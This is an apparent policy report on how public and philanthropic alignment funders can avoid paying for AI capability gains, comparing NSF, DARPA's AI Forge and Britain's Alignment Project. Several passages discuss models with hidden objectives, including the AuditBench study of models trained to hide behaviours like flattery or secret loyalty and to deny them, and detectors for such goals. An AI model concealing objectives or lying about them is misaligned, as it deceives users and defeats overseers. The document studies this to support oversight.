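Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, became 58 percent less likely to make things up, while its scores on standard benchmarks held steady. The probes kept running alongside the trained model and contributed to this improvement, so training alone doesn't account for the whole reduction. A funder that compared benchmark scores before and after training would see no capability spillover, yet the model would be worth more to customers, like the hospital team's self-correcting model.

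Other researchers are trying to use interpretability to improve reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes "initial success" in using internal signals to design rewards and to choose which of a model's attempts to learn from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers can also study how a model changes during training and use the findings to intervene. A developer could use such a method to prevent an unwanted behavior or to help a useful skill develop sooner.

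Many in the field consider these uses a success. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical applications, covers gains in alignment, capability and efficiency. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) defines work as "actionable" if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability, and its examples of good outcomes include better performance as well as better safety. An alignment funder that asked for "actionable interpretability" without further explanation would invite capability proposals.

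Sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular tools, have often brought no gain. They are networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, ideally with one meaning each. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features led to better probes. They sometimes did on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The autoencoders could also help spot poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

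Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025 and made research on them a lower priority, according to a paper cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). On AxBench, a benchmark cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), even simple methods steered a model's behavior better than sparse autoencoders did.

*Position* (2025), a defense of sparse autoencoders, argues that these failures all involved concepts the researchers already had in mind, and that the tool is more promising for discovering unknown ones. If so, it might suit an alignment funder, because auditors looking for unforeseen problems may not have the simpler methods available to engineers improving a known skill. The negative results still matter for safety, because a tool with no advantage in detecting known concepts also has none in detecting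 known dangers.

### Automating alignment research

An automated system for running alignment experiments could advance capabilities much more broadly than any single alignment finding. Suppose a hospital team builds a system that trains 200 versions of its model overnight and keeps those that score highest on a test of whether they admit mistakes. If someone replaces that test with a medical exam, the same system will select the most capable versions instead.

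Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026, plans to invest heavily in this kind of automation. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Resolution had secured $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization. The nonprofit says $52 million of this depends on its hiring and computing needs. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving and others from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the government's alignment fund.

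Much of the work that Resolution describes is ordinary engineering, such as writing instructions for Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, and having one developer's model check the work of another's. AI companies build these agents and have far more computing power, so they probably have similar systems already. In that case, m would be short and the spillover small.

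Resolution's plans for research judgment could matter more. It says current models are worse than the best human researchers at deciding which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. It wants to record how experts decide, partly so that models can learn to do the same. A model that learned to choose good alignment experiments this way might also choose better capability experiments, and companies may not have equivalent data.

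Resolution's emphasis on theory should limit some spillovers. It aims to test ideas with mathematical arguments as well as experiments, and an argument that a method of supervising AI is safe does little to help someone make training cheaper. But it also aims for a better general understanding of how neural networks learn, which could make them easier to improve, as happened with Shockley's amplifier.

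Automation may also help capabilities more than alignment, because it works best when a computer can check the result. A computer can easily measure whether training became cheaper, but not whether a model will stay honest when nobody is testing it. Resolution acknowledges that AI systems make mistakes in work that depends on judgment, that these mistakes are very hard to catch, and that automation may not succeed in time.

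Resolution would probably answer the worry about spillovers by saying that companies are developing AI quickly with or without it, so alignment research done at academic speed will fall behind. That is a strong argument for using automation, but a weaker one for giving the tools away. Resolution plans no large training runs and will publish openly by default, "subject to dual-use review." It also hopes to share its automation systems with similar organizations. A public funder in the same position would need to review the tools as well as the papers, since the tools would be easier to redirect to capabilities work.

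### How often do spillovers happen?

People remember RLHF and H3 because they led to better AI systems. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 alignment projects raised capabilities, and that people remember 9 of those 10 but only 1 in 100 of the others. Nearly half of the roughly 19 projects they remember would have raised capabilities, even though only 1 percent of all the projects did.

Famous cases overstate how often projects have large spillovers, but they may also leave out many small ones. If an engineer at an AI company uses a published probe to fix a training problem, for example, the company has no reason to announce it.

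To estimate a rate, a funder would first need a complete list of projects, compiled before anyone knew the results. The first 60 grants from the British government's alignment fund, announced by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), are one such list. Someone outside each team could record what its grant produced, even if that was nothing. If a project led to a new method, the funder could estimate g by training the same model with and without that method.

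Estimating m would be harder, because once a paper is public, nobody can rediscover its result independently. Before publication, the funder could ask several AI companies whether they already had something similar, but it would have to describe the problem without giving away the answer. The companies might also have commercial reasons not to reply honestly.

Sixty grants would give only a rough estimate of how often grants raise capabilities. If six did, the estimate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 to 20 percent. If none did, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5 percent.

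The sample of 60 projects would be even less informative about rare, large spillovers. If one alignment project in 200 led to something as commercially important as RLHF, the sample would have a 74 percent chance of including no such project.

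## What current public alignment programs include, exclude and require

A funder can rarely undo a capability spillover, so the rules it sets before the research begins matter a lot. Three public programs show how governments have written those rules so far. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 and 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, and DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026.

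There are four main documents. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is the solicitation for the program of the same name. DARPA's *AI Forge* is a report on the problems the agency wants solved, and *About AI Forge* is by GovSignals, the company that runs that program's website. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* is the home page of the British fund.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge | Alignment Project |
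|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems that learn from data, with clearly stated safety guarantees | 15 challenges in interpretability, control and robustness to attack | Preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or from attempting them |
| Excluded work | Safety gains that come mainly from better standard performance; work that ignores safety; defense against attackers | None named in the challenge report | None named in the research goals |
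| Largest grant | $1.5 million | $1.5 million in the first cycle | £1 million |
| Length | Up to three or four years | 12 months | Apparently four to six months |
| Checks on progress | Annual reports | Final demonstration | Progress updates and regular meetings |
| Sharing of results | Public summary at the end | Permissive open-source license | Updates to the Institute |
| Role of AI companies | None in choosing projects | Advise the program and help set its agenda | Several help pay for it |

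The programs disagree on what belongs in the field. NSF excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, while DARPA made it one of AI Forge's three areas. A paper on such defenses would therefore count as off-target if NSF had funded it but not if DARPA had.

### NSF's rule against ordinary performance gains

NSF and two philanthropic partners, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), planned to spend $20 million over two years. Universities and nonprofits could propose research on the safety of any system with a part that learns from data, such as a driverless car or a program that analyzes medical scans.

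The solicitation's most unusual rule excluded projects that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics," such as accuracy. NSF would have rejected a proposal from the hospital team to train a larger model on more medical text because a more accurate model would make fewer dangerous mistakes. It could have accepted a monitor that recognizes when a patient's notes are unlike anything in the model's training data and passes the summary to a nurse. The monitor would make the hospital safer even if the model got no better at summarizing.

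The rule is a test of additionality, like the advice of Ren and colleagues on safety benchmarks. It doesn't screen out capability spillovers, because a project can aim directly at safety and still make models better or cheaper.

NSF even invited some work that could have this effect. It asked researchers to inspect the internal logic of trained models to find unexpected behavior, and to develop "methods for improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic." "Performance" could mean how safely a system behaves, which would be consistent with the exclusion, or performance in general, which would make this a request for capability research. The first reading is more likely because the rest of the passage is about safety, but an applicant could have relied on either.

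For example, the hospital team might discover that its model mixes up doses because it loses track of which drug a number belongs to when the notes are long. If the team could find and repair the faulty mechanism, patients would be safer, but the repair might also help the model work through long contracts or computer programs. Because of the word "primarily", reviewers would have to judge whether this is a safety project with a useful side effect or a memory improvement that also improves safety, and they could disagree.

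NSF's other requirements probably did more to keep projects on topic. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, name the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would measure and test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the required sections on these points. The hospital team might have promised that its system would flag 99 percent of invented drug doses in adult patients' notes. A researcher with a new way to cut training costs would struggle to make a comparable promise about safety.

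Precise guarantees are easier to make about a robot than about a language model that might deceive its users. An engineer can specify how far a robot arm must stay from a person, but researchers still disagree about how to measure deception. Strictly requiring such guarantees may therefore exclude some of the problems that alignment funders care about most.

After making an award, NSF relied on annual reports to follow the work. A missing report could delay later payments and the researcher's other proposals, but the solicitation set no technical milestones. If a team had found in its first year that its method made training much cheaper, NSF might have learned of it only from the annual report.

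### The projects NSF funded

NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, about half of the planned budget. In the table, "check" means a project's main result would detect, measure or limit unsafe behavior. "Improvement" means it would also change how a system learns or performs.

| Universities | What the team planned to develop | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Methods for detecting unfamiliar data | Check |
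| Princeton | A monitor that steps in when a robot becomes unsafe | Check |
| Harvard | Mathematical assurances for generative AI such as ChatGPT | Check |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Safety assessments for autonomous systems | Check |
| UCLA, Illinois | Ways to test and enforce limits on what AI programs generate | Check |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Learning systems for power grids that can handle rare events | Improvement |
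| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | Improvement |
| Pennsylvania | A reinforcement learning framework with precise safety limits | Improvement |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles | Improvement |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Systems that balance safety risks against learning from new surroundings | Improvement |
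| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving cars, and fixes for the failures they reveal | Improvement |

None of the 11 clearly breaks the exclusion, because each aims directly at safety. But more than half would also let AI systems do more. For instance, an electricity company that won't let a program learn by trial and error on a live grid might allow it if a method guaranteed safe behavior. That would be a capability spillover under the definition used here, even though it is also what NSF wanted.

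These spillovers would probably do little to advance the large language models that worry most alignment funders, and the program may also have contributed little to aligning those models. This is because only the Harvard project and the one at UCLA and Illinois are plainly about generative AI, while most of the others concern robots, vehicles or power systems.

The summaries are only a sentence or two long, and NSF published them to present its program in a good light. They are weaker evidence than the abstracts and applications that auditors read when they checked nanotechnology safety labels. Checking the exclusion properly would mean reading the teams' later papers to see whether they measured safety directly or mostly reported better accuracy.

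### AI Forge: what DARPA wants from universities

DARPA's earlier Explainable AI program funded research on explaining AI decisions. AI Forge is broader and carries out an instruction in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. DARPA and NSF run it with a government standards center, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation when the program began. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center has since taken that name.

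The military needs AI that can operate where lives are at stake, work with old equipment and pass strict certification. DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect the research needed to build such AI because it brings them no immediate profit. This argument is convincing for work like connecting a model to an old weapons system, but less convincing for interpretability in general, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have their own interpretability teams.

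Neither the challenge report nor the answers to applicants' questions on the program's website rule out work that raises capabilities. The program's sponsors might not want such a rule. When the program was announced, an NSF official predicted that it "will propel advancements in AI capabilities" for the benefit of national security.

Much of the interpretability research would fit an alignment program well. In one challenge, DARPA wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision, so that an operator can predict how a system will behave under stress. In another, it wants automatic explanations suited to different users, but warns that a fluent explanation can be false and lead people to trust a system too much. This was also a danger in the Explainable AI program.

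The challenge on scientific discovery is harder to classify. DARPA says it aims to advance AI systems that can plan and carry out complex research on computers. Most of the details concern evaluation, such as how to tell whether a system's hypotheses, proofs and experiments are correct when they are beyond the expertise of the people checking them. The fields DARPA lists include chemistry, biology and AI itself.

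Better evaluation would help people catch mistakes in AI-written research, including alignment research, but it could also speed up capabilities research. DARPA wants automated judges of scientific work, and a reliable judge can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, as the reward model does in RLHF. A company could use one to train a model to produce AI research that scores highly. A funder can't easily support only the safe use, because both uses need the same judge.

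The purpose of the control thrust is to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to keep people able to direct and correct them as the systems become more capable. This is close to the definition of alignment.

The adversarial robustness thrust covers AI systems that keep working under attack. One of its challenges concerns continual learning, which lets a model keep learning from new data during use. Without it, companies and armies have to retrain models periodically, which DARPA considers too slow for a changing battlefield. DARPA believes the benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks, and wants to prevent attackers from corrupting models with false data.

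Whether protecting continual learning from attackers counts as safety research depends on what developers would do without that protection. If they would use continual learning anyway, the protection makes their systems safer. If they are holding back because it is insecure, the protection removes that obstacle, and more systems will change their behavior after passing safety tests. DARPA's report doesn't compare these possibilities because it assumes the military needs the capability.

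### How AI Forge awards and shares its work

According to GovSignals, a university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. A governing council picks some applicants to present at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council. The first cycle's cap of $1.5 million covered labor and overhead, and applicants estimated their computing needs separately. Before the competition, DARPA mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more in a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), and said it expected to fund several each year.

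These terms seem unlikely to bring many new people into alignment research. If 100 universities applied in a cycle and five won $1.5 million each, the expected award would be only $75,000 per applicant. In Myers's study of the NIH, expected funding had to rise fourfold to move a scientist by one standard deviation. A university that can enter only one team also has good reason to choose one already working on the topic.

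A demonstration, like a benchmark score, tests a tool reasonably well but is a poor test of whether researchers understand a model. The published process also has no stage between the award and the demonstration, so DARPA has no scheduled point at which to reconsider a project whose results turn out to be more useful for capabilities.

Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0. Such a license lets anyone, including a company that wants to build a stronger model, use, change and sell the software.

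DARPA is much stricter about who does the research. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and foreign participants need approval before their team can pitch. These restrictions may protect sensitive information during a project, but they do little to keep its results in the United States, since developers in any country can download the code once a team publishes it under an open license.

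DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, in four areas instead of three. None of the new titles mentions continual learning. The challenge on scientific discovery now appears to be "Verify Scientific Outputs of AI Systems that Exceed Human Expertise," which sounds more like a safety problem than the old description did. Titles are weak evidence of what DARPA will fund, but frequent revision gives the agency a chance to drop topics that turn out to be mostly about capabilities.

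The program's awards cannot yet be checked the way NSF's can. After the first cycle closed to applicants, the program's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project defines its scope by what the research is for. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project should help address either how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger our collective security, even if they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. The Institute lists problems in several disciplines, from theory to experiments, but also welcomes projects on other problems.

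This breadth should help bring in people who would not answer a narrow call, such as cognitive scientists. The Air Force results also suggest that very specific topics can waste money. But the two questions don't clearly separate alignment from capabilities. A company that trains its model to follow instructions more closely could say it is designing a system that doesn't attempt dangerous actions, and be partly right.

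Staff at the AI Security Institute can judge such cases as they come up. For the first round, the Institute planned for shortlisted applicants to spend four weeks revising their proposals with a research sponsor. A sponsor with a technical background could use that time to ask who else would want the results and whether a safer version of the project would answer the same question. The sponsor could also unintentionally teach applicants how to describe their old work as alignment.

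Applications for the first round opened on July 30, 2025 and closed on September 10, and the Institute planned to tell applicants a week later whether they had been shortlisted. A week is enough time to remove proposals that are plainly off topic, but not to compare each one with the applicant's earlier papers.

The fund awarded over £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of around £450,000 each. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* refers to a "four-to-six-month project duration." If most projects were that short, a capability spillover would often appear only after the grant ended. Grant recipients must report on financial and other measures of performance and meet the AI Security Institute regularly, so the institute should at least learn of anything unexpected during the project.

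Winners can also get cloud computing, credits for using AI models, and help from the Institute's researchers. The fund offers private investment for commercial alignment products, which could keep a team working after its grant runs out. But this investment rewards teams whose results sell, and customers may care more about a model's usefulness than its safety.

In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, according to the fund's website, a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, though the Institute expected to run other academic grant programs. A gap between rounds could lead researchers to return to their old subjects, as many biomedical researchers did when the NIH's targeted money ran out.

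### The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute

The new funding that the government announced for the Institute in October 2026 may not fill this gap. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the funding's purposes as testing, research and technical standards. It doesn't mention grants for outside alignment researchers, though "research" could include them.

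Standards seem to be a priority. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said that the Institute would play a significant role in shaping them and would publish its first list of areas for progress that day. Testing and standards carry a different spillover risk than grants do. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't make the model better at helping, but companies can train on a published test, and a standard that makes customers trust AI will lead them to use it more.

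If most of the money stays inside the Institute, the government will have more control over what researchers there publish, but it will also depend more on one organization's ideas about which problems matter. The Alignment Project's 60 teams could each try a different approach, while a central laboratory will probably try fewer.

### What AI companies contribute

Companies help fund the British program and help decide what AI Forge's research is about. NSF did more than either program to keep outside funders from gaining influence. Its philanthropic partners could watch the review process and read unsigned reviews, but NSF made the decisions, and the partners' employees couldn't take part in any proposal.

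OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and the British research agency ARIA. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told the UK government that no organization could solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams should test different assumptions and approaches. This is a good reason for a company to fund outsiders, because its own researchers share its tools and ideas and may find it awkward to show that its main alignment method doesn't work.

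Companies can also offer access to the most powerful models, which governments can't easily buy. An alignment method that works on a small open model may fail on a much larger one, and without access, a university team might never find out. AI Forge and the Alignment Project both offer credits for using models. These credits normally let a researcher send questions to a model and read its answers, which is enough to test whether it deceives people. Most interpretability research involves reading the model's internal activity, which requires the company to grant deeper access.

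Close contact between researchers and AI companies makes the companies more likely to use the results. The companies train the models, so a technique for detecting deception does little good unless they adopt it. A company engineer who has followed a project for a year will know its findings and whether they would work in practice.

The main objection is that companies may steer the agenda toward their own needs. DARPA wanted a consensus and chose AI Forge's challenges after a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. Companies are unlikely to agree to a challenge whose results could embarrass them or delay their products. The list includes continual learning, which would make the companies' models more useful to customers. That doesn't prove the companies put it there, because the military had its own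 reasons to want it.

In *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026), who runs AI Forge at DARPA, presented the companies as the program's scientific advisory board. The slides also list intellectual property, early software releases and a "talent pool," apparently as benefits for the companies. DARPA tells the companies that the program lets them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent."

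Companies may also see ideas before anyone has funded them. In its request for information, DARPA required universities to let experts from AI companies read their responses once the companies joined the program. Those responses described each university's strengths and interests rather than finished inventions, so the immediate risk is small. If companies could read full proposals, they might pursue the most profitable ideas first, including those the program had rejected.

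Another objection is that public programs and company donations may crowd out the companies' own safety research. Let G be the government's money, and let C be the companies' contribution. The total increase in spending on alignment research is then:

increase = G × (1 − r) + C × (1 − s)

Here r is the amount by which companies cut their own safety budgets for each pound of public money, and s is the share of their contribution that they would have spent on safety research anyway. Suppose a government puts in £20 million and companies add £6 million. If r and s are both zero, safety spending rises by £26 million. If the companies would have spent half of their £6 million on safety anyway (s = 0.5), it rises by £23 million. If they also cut their own safety budgets by 25 pence for each public pound (r = 0.25), it rises by only £18 million, less than the government alone put in.

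Outsiders can't observe r or s, because they don't know what the companies would have spent otherwise. In the Department of Energy's program, some companies did less work on a technology when firms elsewhere won grants for it, so r could be above zero. But AI companies are still competing for customers who want reliable models, and a few million pounds is a tiny part of their budgets. A fund the size of the Alignment Project seems unlikely to have changed those budgets much.

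Public funding can do some good even when it replaces research a company would have done itself, because a university team will usually publish results for other developers to use, and the company might have kept them private.

Model credits are harder to value than cash. HM Treasury reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would give up to £200 million in credits to a new biosecurity laboratory, alongside £100 million of public money. A company probably values credits at the price its customers pay, which can be well above what it costs to run the models. The credits also tie the laboratory's researchers to the donors' products. If an alignment fund counted such credits as co-funding at full value, it would overstate both what the companies had given up and how much freedom its researchers had.

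### Would these rules have stopped RLHF?

We can test the three scopes on research whose results are already known. In the table, we treat RLHF, the induction heads study and the H3 model as proposals submitted to each of the three programs before the work began.

| Proposal | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train AI systems on people's choices (RLHF) | Possible, if the team could define and test safety precisely | Fits the purpose of the control thrust | Fits the question about designing systems that don't attempt harm |
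| Find the circuits behind in-context learning (induction heads) | Possible, if the team linked it to a safety guarantee | Fits the first interpretability challenge | Possible, if the team linked it to dangerous actions |
| Build a faster alternative to the transformer (H3) | Outside the scope | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |

RLHF would have had a good chance of funding in two of the three programs. NSF's demand for precise evidence might have disqualified it, but the exclusion of work on standard performance probably wouldn't have. RLHF was aimed directly at making systems do what people want, and it later made InstructGPT worse on several standard tests. Its commercial value came from producing answers that customers preferred, which accuracy on standard tasks doesn't measure.

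The induction heads study would have been an even easier case for a reviewer, because it only explained how existing models work. It contributed to capabilities when another team used its findings to design H3. Even if all three programs had rejected that team, it could still have read the published paper.

These scopes therefore exclude capability research if applicants describe it honestly, but they would allow the alignment work that led to the best-known spillovers into capabilities. They also don't require teams to measure whether a new method makes a model more capable. DARPA's Explainable AI teams did measure this, by tracking performance alongside explanations.

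## Writing an interpretability program: scope rules, milestones and dual-use review

Suppose a government has $20 million for interpretability research and wants to avoid paying for capabilities. It plans 16 two-year grants of about $1 million each. The other $4 million covers a team that tests the results ($2 million), dual-use review ($500,000), a follow-up study of the applicants ($1 million) and a reserve ($500,000). A fifth of the budget is a lot to spend outside the research teams, although other programs could reuse the tests.

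One university team applies to build a detector for hidden objectives, goals a model pursues without revealing them. For example, a hospital's model might favor one company's drugs and deny it when asked. The team would look for signs of such a goal in the model's internal activity.

Another team wants to make models faster by finding the parts that contribute nothing to a given answer and skipping them. It hopes to cut running costs by 30 percent and points out that hospitals could spend the savings on safety checks.

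The last team wants to build an AI agent that does interpretability research. The agent would guess what a part of a model does, run experiments to test the guess, and write up the results. DARPA lists automated interpretability among AI Forge's challenges, because human experts can't keep up with the analysis as models grow.

### Three ways to write the scope rule

The simplest rule accepts any project that studies the internal workings of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* comes close to this. It recommends grants, prizes, tax credits and purchase commitments for interpretability, and sets no condition on capabilities. All three proposals would pass under this rule, and the speed-up team could state its aim openly.

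Under a stricter rule, a project must make AI safer mainly by helping people detect, understand or prevent behavior that developers or users don't intend. The detector meets this rule, but the speed-up as written doesn't, because it makes patients safer only if a hospital chooses to spend the savings on safety. The speed-up's team could still argue that hidden objectives may sit in parts of a model that ordinary answers don't use, so finding those parts is safety research and the extra speed is a bonus. Reviewers would struggle to disprove this argument, and it might be true.

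Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, used a version of this rule in a 2026 call for interpretability research on deceptive behavior. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project. Projects to improve a model's reasoning or distill its knowledge were out of scope unless they also assessed the effect on detecting or reducing deception. Read literally, this would let the speed-up team qualify by adding one deception test. Reviewers could still have rejected its proposal, since they also judged whether proposals engaged with the intention behind the call.

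Under the third rule, projects should improve safety at fixed capability. This follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety researchers measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, and show that it improves the balance between them. They gave the example of image classifiers that recognize when a picture is unlike anything in their training data. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve this ability without making the classifier much more accurate.

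This rule has to hold costs fixed as well as test scores. A speed-up is designed to leave a model's scores unchanged, so a rule based only on scores would not count it as a capability gain. Even if the rule includes costs, the team could spend the 30 percent it saves on running a safety monitor. The combined system would then be safer, equally capable and no more expensive. But anyone could copy the speed-up and leave out the monitor, so the funder has to test each part of a method that someone could use on its own.

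The agent is missed for a different reason. It doesn't change any particular model, so there are no before and after versions to compare. Its effect on capabilities depends on what people ask it to study.

| Scope rule | Detector | Speed-up | Agent | How an applicant could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Admits | Admits | Admits | No need to |
| Main route to safety | Admits | Rejects | Probably admits | Describe the capability gain as a side effect |
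| Safety gains at fixed capability | Admits | Rejects, if costs count | Admits, for lack of anything to measure | Bundle the gain with a safety feature that uses it up |

A funder can apply the route rule to a proposal, but it can apply the fixed-capability rule properly only to results. It therefore makes sense to select projects by their route to safety and make the capability measurements a condition of the grant. The solicitation might say:

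> Projects must help people detect, understand or prevent behavior that a model's developers or users do not intend. A project is out of scope if its main result would be a faster, cheaper or more capable model. Each team must name a safety measure and report how every separately usable part of its method changes a model's capabilities and costs.

Such a rule will shrink the pool of applicants. If the topic rule would attract 200 teams and this one attracts 120, the program still has more than seven applicants for each of its 16 grants. The loss matters only if some of the 80 teams that didn't apply would have been among the best 16. Many of those teams probably work far from safety research, and the NIH evidence suggests that an ordinary grant wouldn't shift their research very far. The Air Force's experience is a better reason to worry, since its most specific topics did worst. The draft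 above therefore restricts a project's purpose but leaves the method open.

Some researchers also argue that they must advance capabilities to study certain safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to develop the capabilities. This reply is convincing for a program with only 16 grants, but less so for a government trying to cover the whole field.

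### Checking the proposals before the award

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers, part of which works as a checklist for capability side effects. It asks how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and how it could speed up capabilities. The remaining questions on this subject have yes-or-no answers. Here is how a reviewer might answer them:

| Question | Detector | Speed-up | Agent |
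|---|---|---|---|
| Does it advance tasks that capability researchers usually work on? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it help with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning or doing research? | No | Yes | Yes |
| In people, does general cognitive ability strongly predict the skill? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Does it improve safety by way of capabilities? | No | Yes | Partly |

No single answer is decisive, but the checklist flags the agent, which the fixed-capability rule missed. It might also have flagged RLHF, which the scopes of current public programs would probably have allowed. The same 2022 paper warned that training language models on users' preferences can make them more generally capable, because users prefer smarter models. The warning came before ChatGPT, but it was only partly a prediction because InstructGPT had already shown how well such training worked.

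The questionnaire's weakness is that researchers assess their own work. In one completed example, on a method for making image classifiers resistant to attack, the researchers mentioned that related research had improved language models, but they left the boxes for capability side effects blank because that research wasn't part of the paper. A funder should care about such follow-up work, since H3 was a follow-up to the induction heads study.

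Researchers who admit a risk don't necessarily act on it, either. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Researchers recognized that others could misuse the work in 57 percent of the papers but reported countermeasures in only 15 percent. A reviewer should therefore fill in the checklist separately and ask the team to explain any differences. The team should also say what it will do if the risk materializes.

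The agent could help both safety and capabilities, so the funder has to compare the two effects. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, proposed doing this by looking at the order in which technologies arrive. A society can lower its risk by delaying dangerous technologies or by bringing forward those that make them safer, defend against them or replace them. Suppose the agent could affect two dates:

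| | Good detectors arrive in | Models that hide objectives well arrive in | Months without a good detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 24 months | 18 months | 6 |
| Agent that mostly helps interpretability | 16 months | 17 months | 0 |
| Agent that greatly helps capabilities too | 16 months | 8 months | 8 |

The agent brings detectors forward by eight months in both lower rows, but in the last row it leaves people worse off than if nobody had built it. The agent helps only if it speeds up the development of detectors more than that of the models they are meant to check.

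Nobody can forecast these dates to the month. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledged that their approach requires people to anticipate a technology's effects and influence its timing, and concluded that both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) renamed the idea and reached the same conclusion. For the agent, the funder may only be able to say which row is more likely.

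The team's design can make the middle row more likely. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave their agent tools for reading a model's internal activity and swapping in activity from another run, but none for training models. By contrast, the agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) repeatedly rewrites small prediction models to make them more accurate and easier for other AI systems to understand. It works on tables of data, so the stakes are low, but a funder who paid for that kind of system would also be paying for accuracy. The invented program could fund the agent on condition that it has only tools for inspection. Somebody could add training tools later, which is a reason to review its release too.

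Refusing to fund the speed-up won't prevent it. Sandberg reviews past attempts to control technology in *Differential Technology Development* and finds that bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to have it are strong, and when many parties are involved. All three conditions apply to making AI models faster. An AI company will probably pay for the work instead, which leaves the government's $1 million for other research. Sandberg also thinks speeding up protective technologies deserves more attention than slowing down risky ones. A grant program is better suited to the former.

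### Pairing safety milestones with capability reports

If the program had only the topic rule, the funder would also have to write milestones for the speed-up project, such as cutting running costs by 15 percent after one year and 30 percent after two. Any sensible milestone for it would be a capability target, another sign that the project doesn't belong in the program.

To test the detector, the testing team could plant objectives in models and count how many it finds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) showed in *AuditBench* that this is practical. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and also trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The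 best extra tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

Tools that read the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that only examined the models' answers. An interpretability milestone should therefore require the detector to beat methods that don't look inside the model. Otherwise, the program might pay for a complicated way to learn what a good set of prompts would have revealed. Schmidt Sciences set the same requirement in its call.

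All 56 models in this benchmark had a hidden objective, so it can't be used to measure how often a tool raises a false alarm. Hidden objectives may be rare, in which case most alarms could be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have one. A detector that catches 70 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag about 57 models, only 7 of them correctly. The funder's tests should therefore include many models with no planted objective.

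They also need enough models that have an objective to find. If the detector finds 70 percent of the objectives and the best rival method finds 58 percent, the difference could easily be luck in a test of 40 models, but is unlikely to be luck in a test of 200.

Checking whether the agent can reproduce human researchers' published analyses of a model's circuits seems to be an unreliable test. Haklay and colleagues tried this on six analyses, and their agent seemed to do fairly well. But the language model behind it appeared to have memorized at least one of the analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. An ordinary language model that was given a fixed set of experimental results and couldn't choose its own experiments did about as well. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. For example, one component was supposed to attend to the previous word, but in a wider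 test it attended most strongly to that word only 42 percent of the time.

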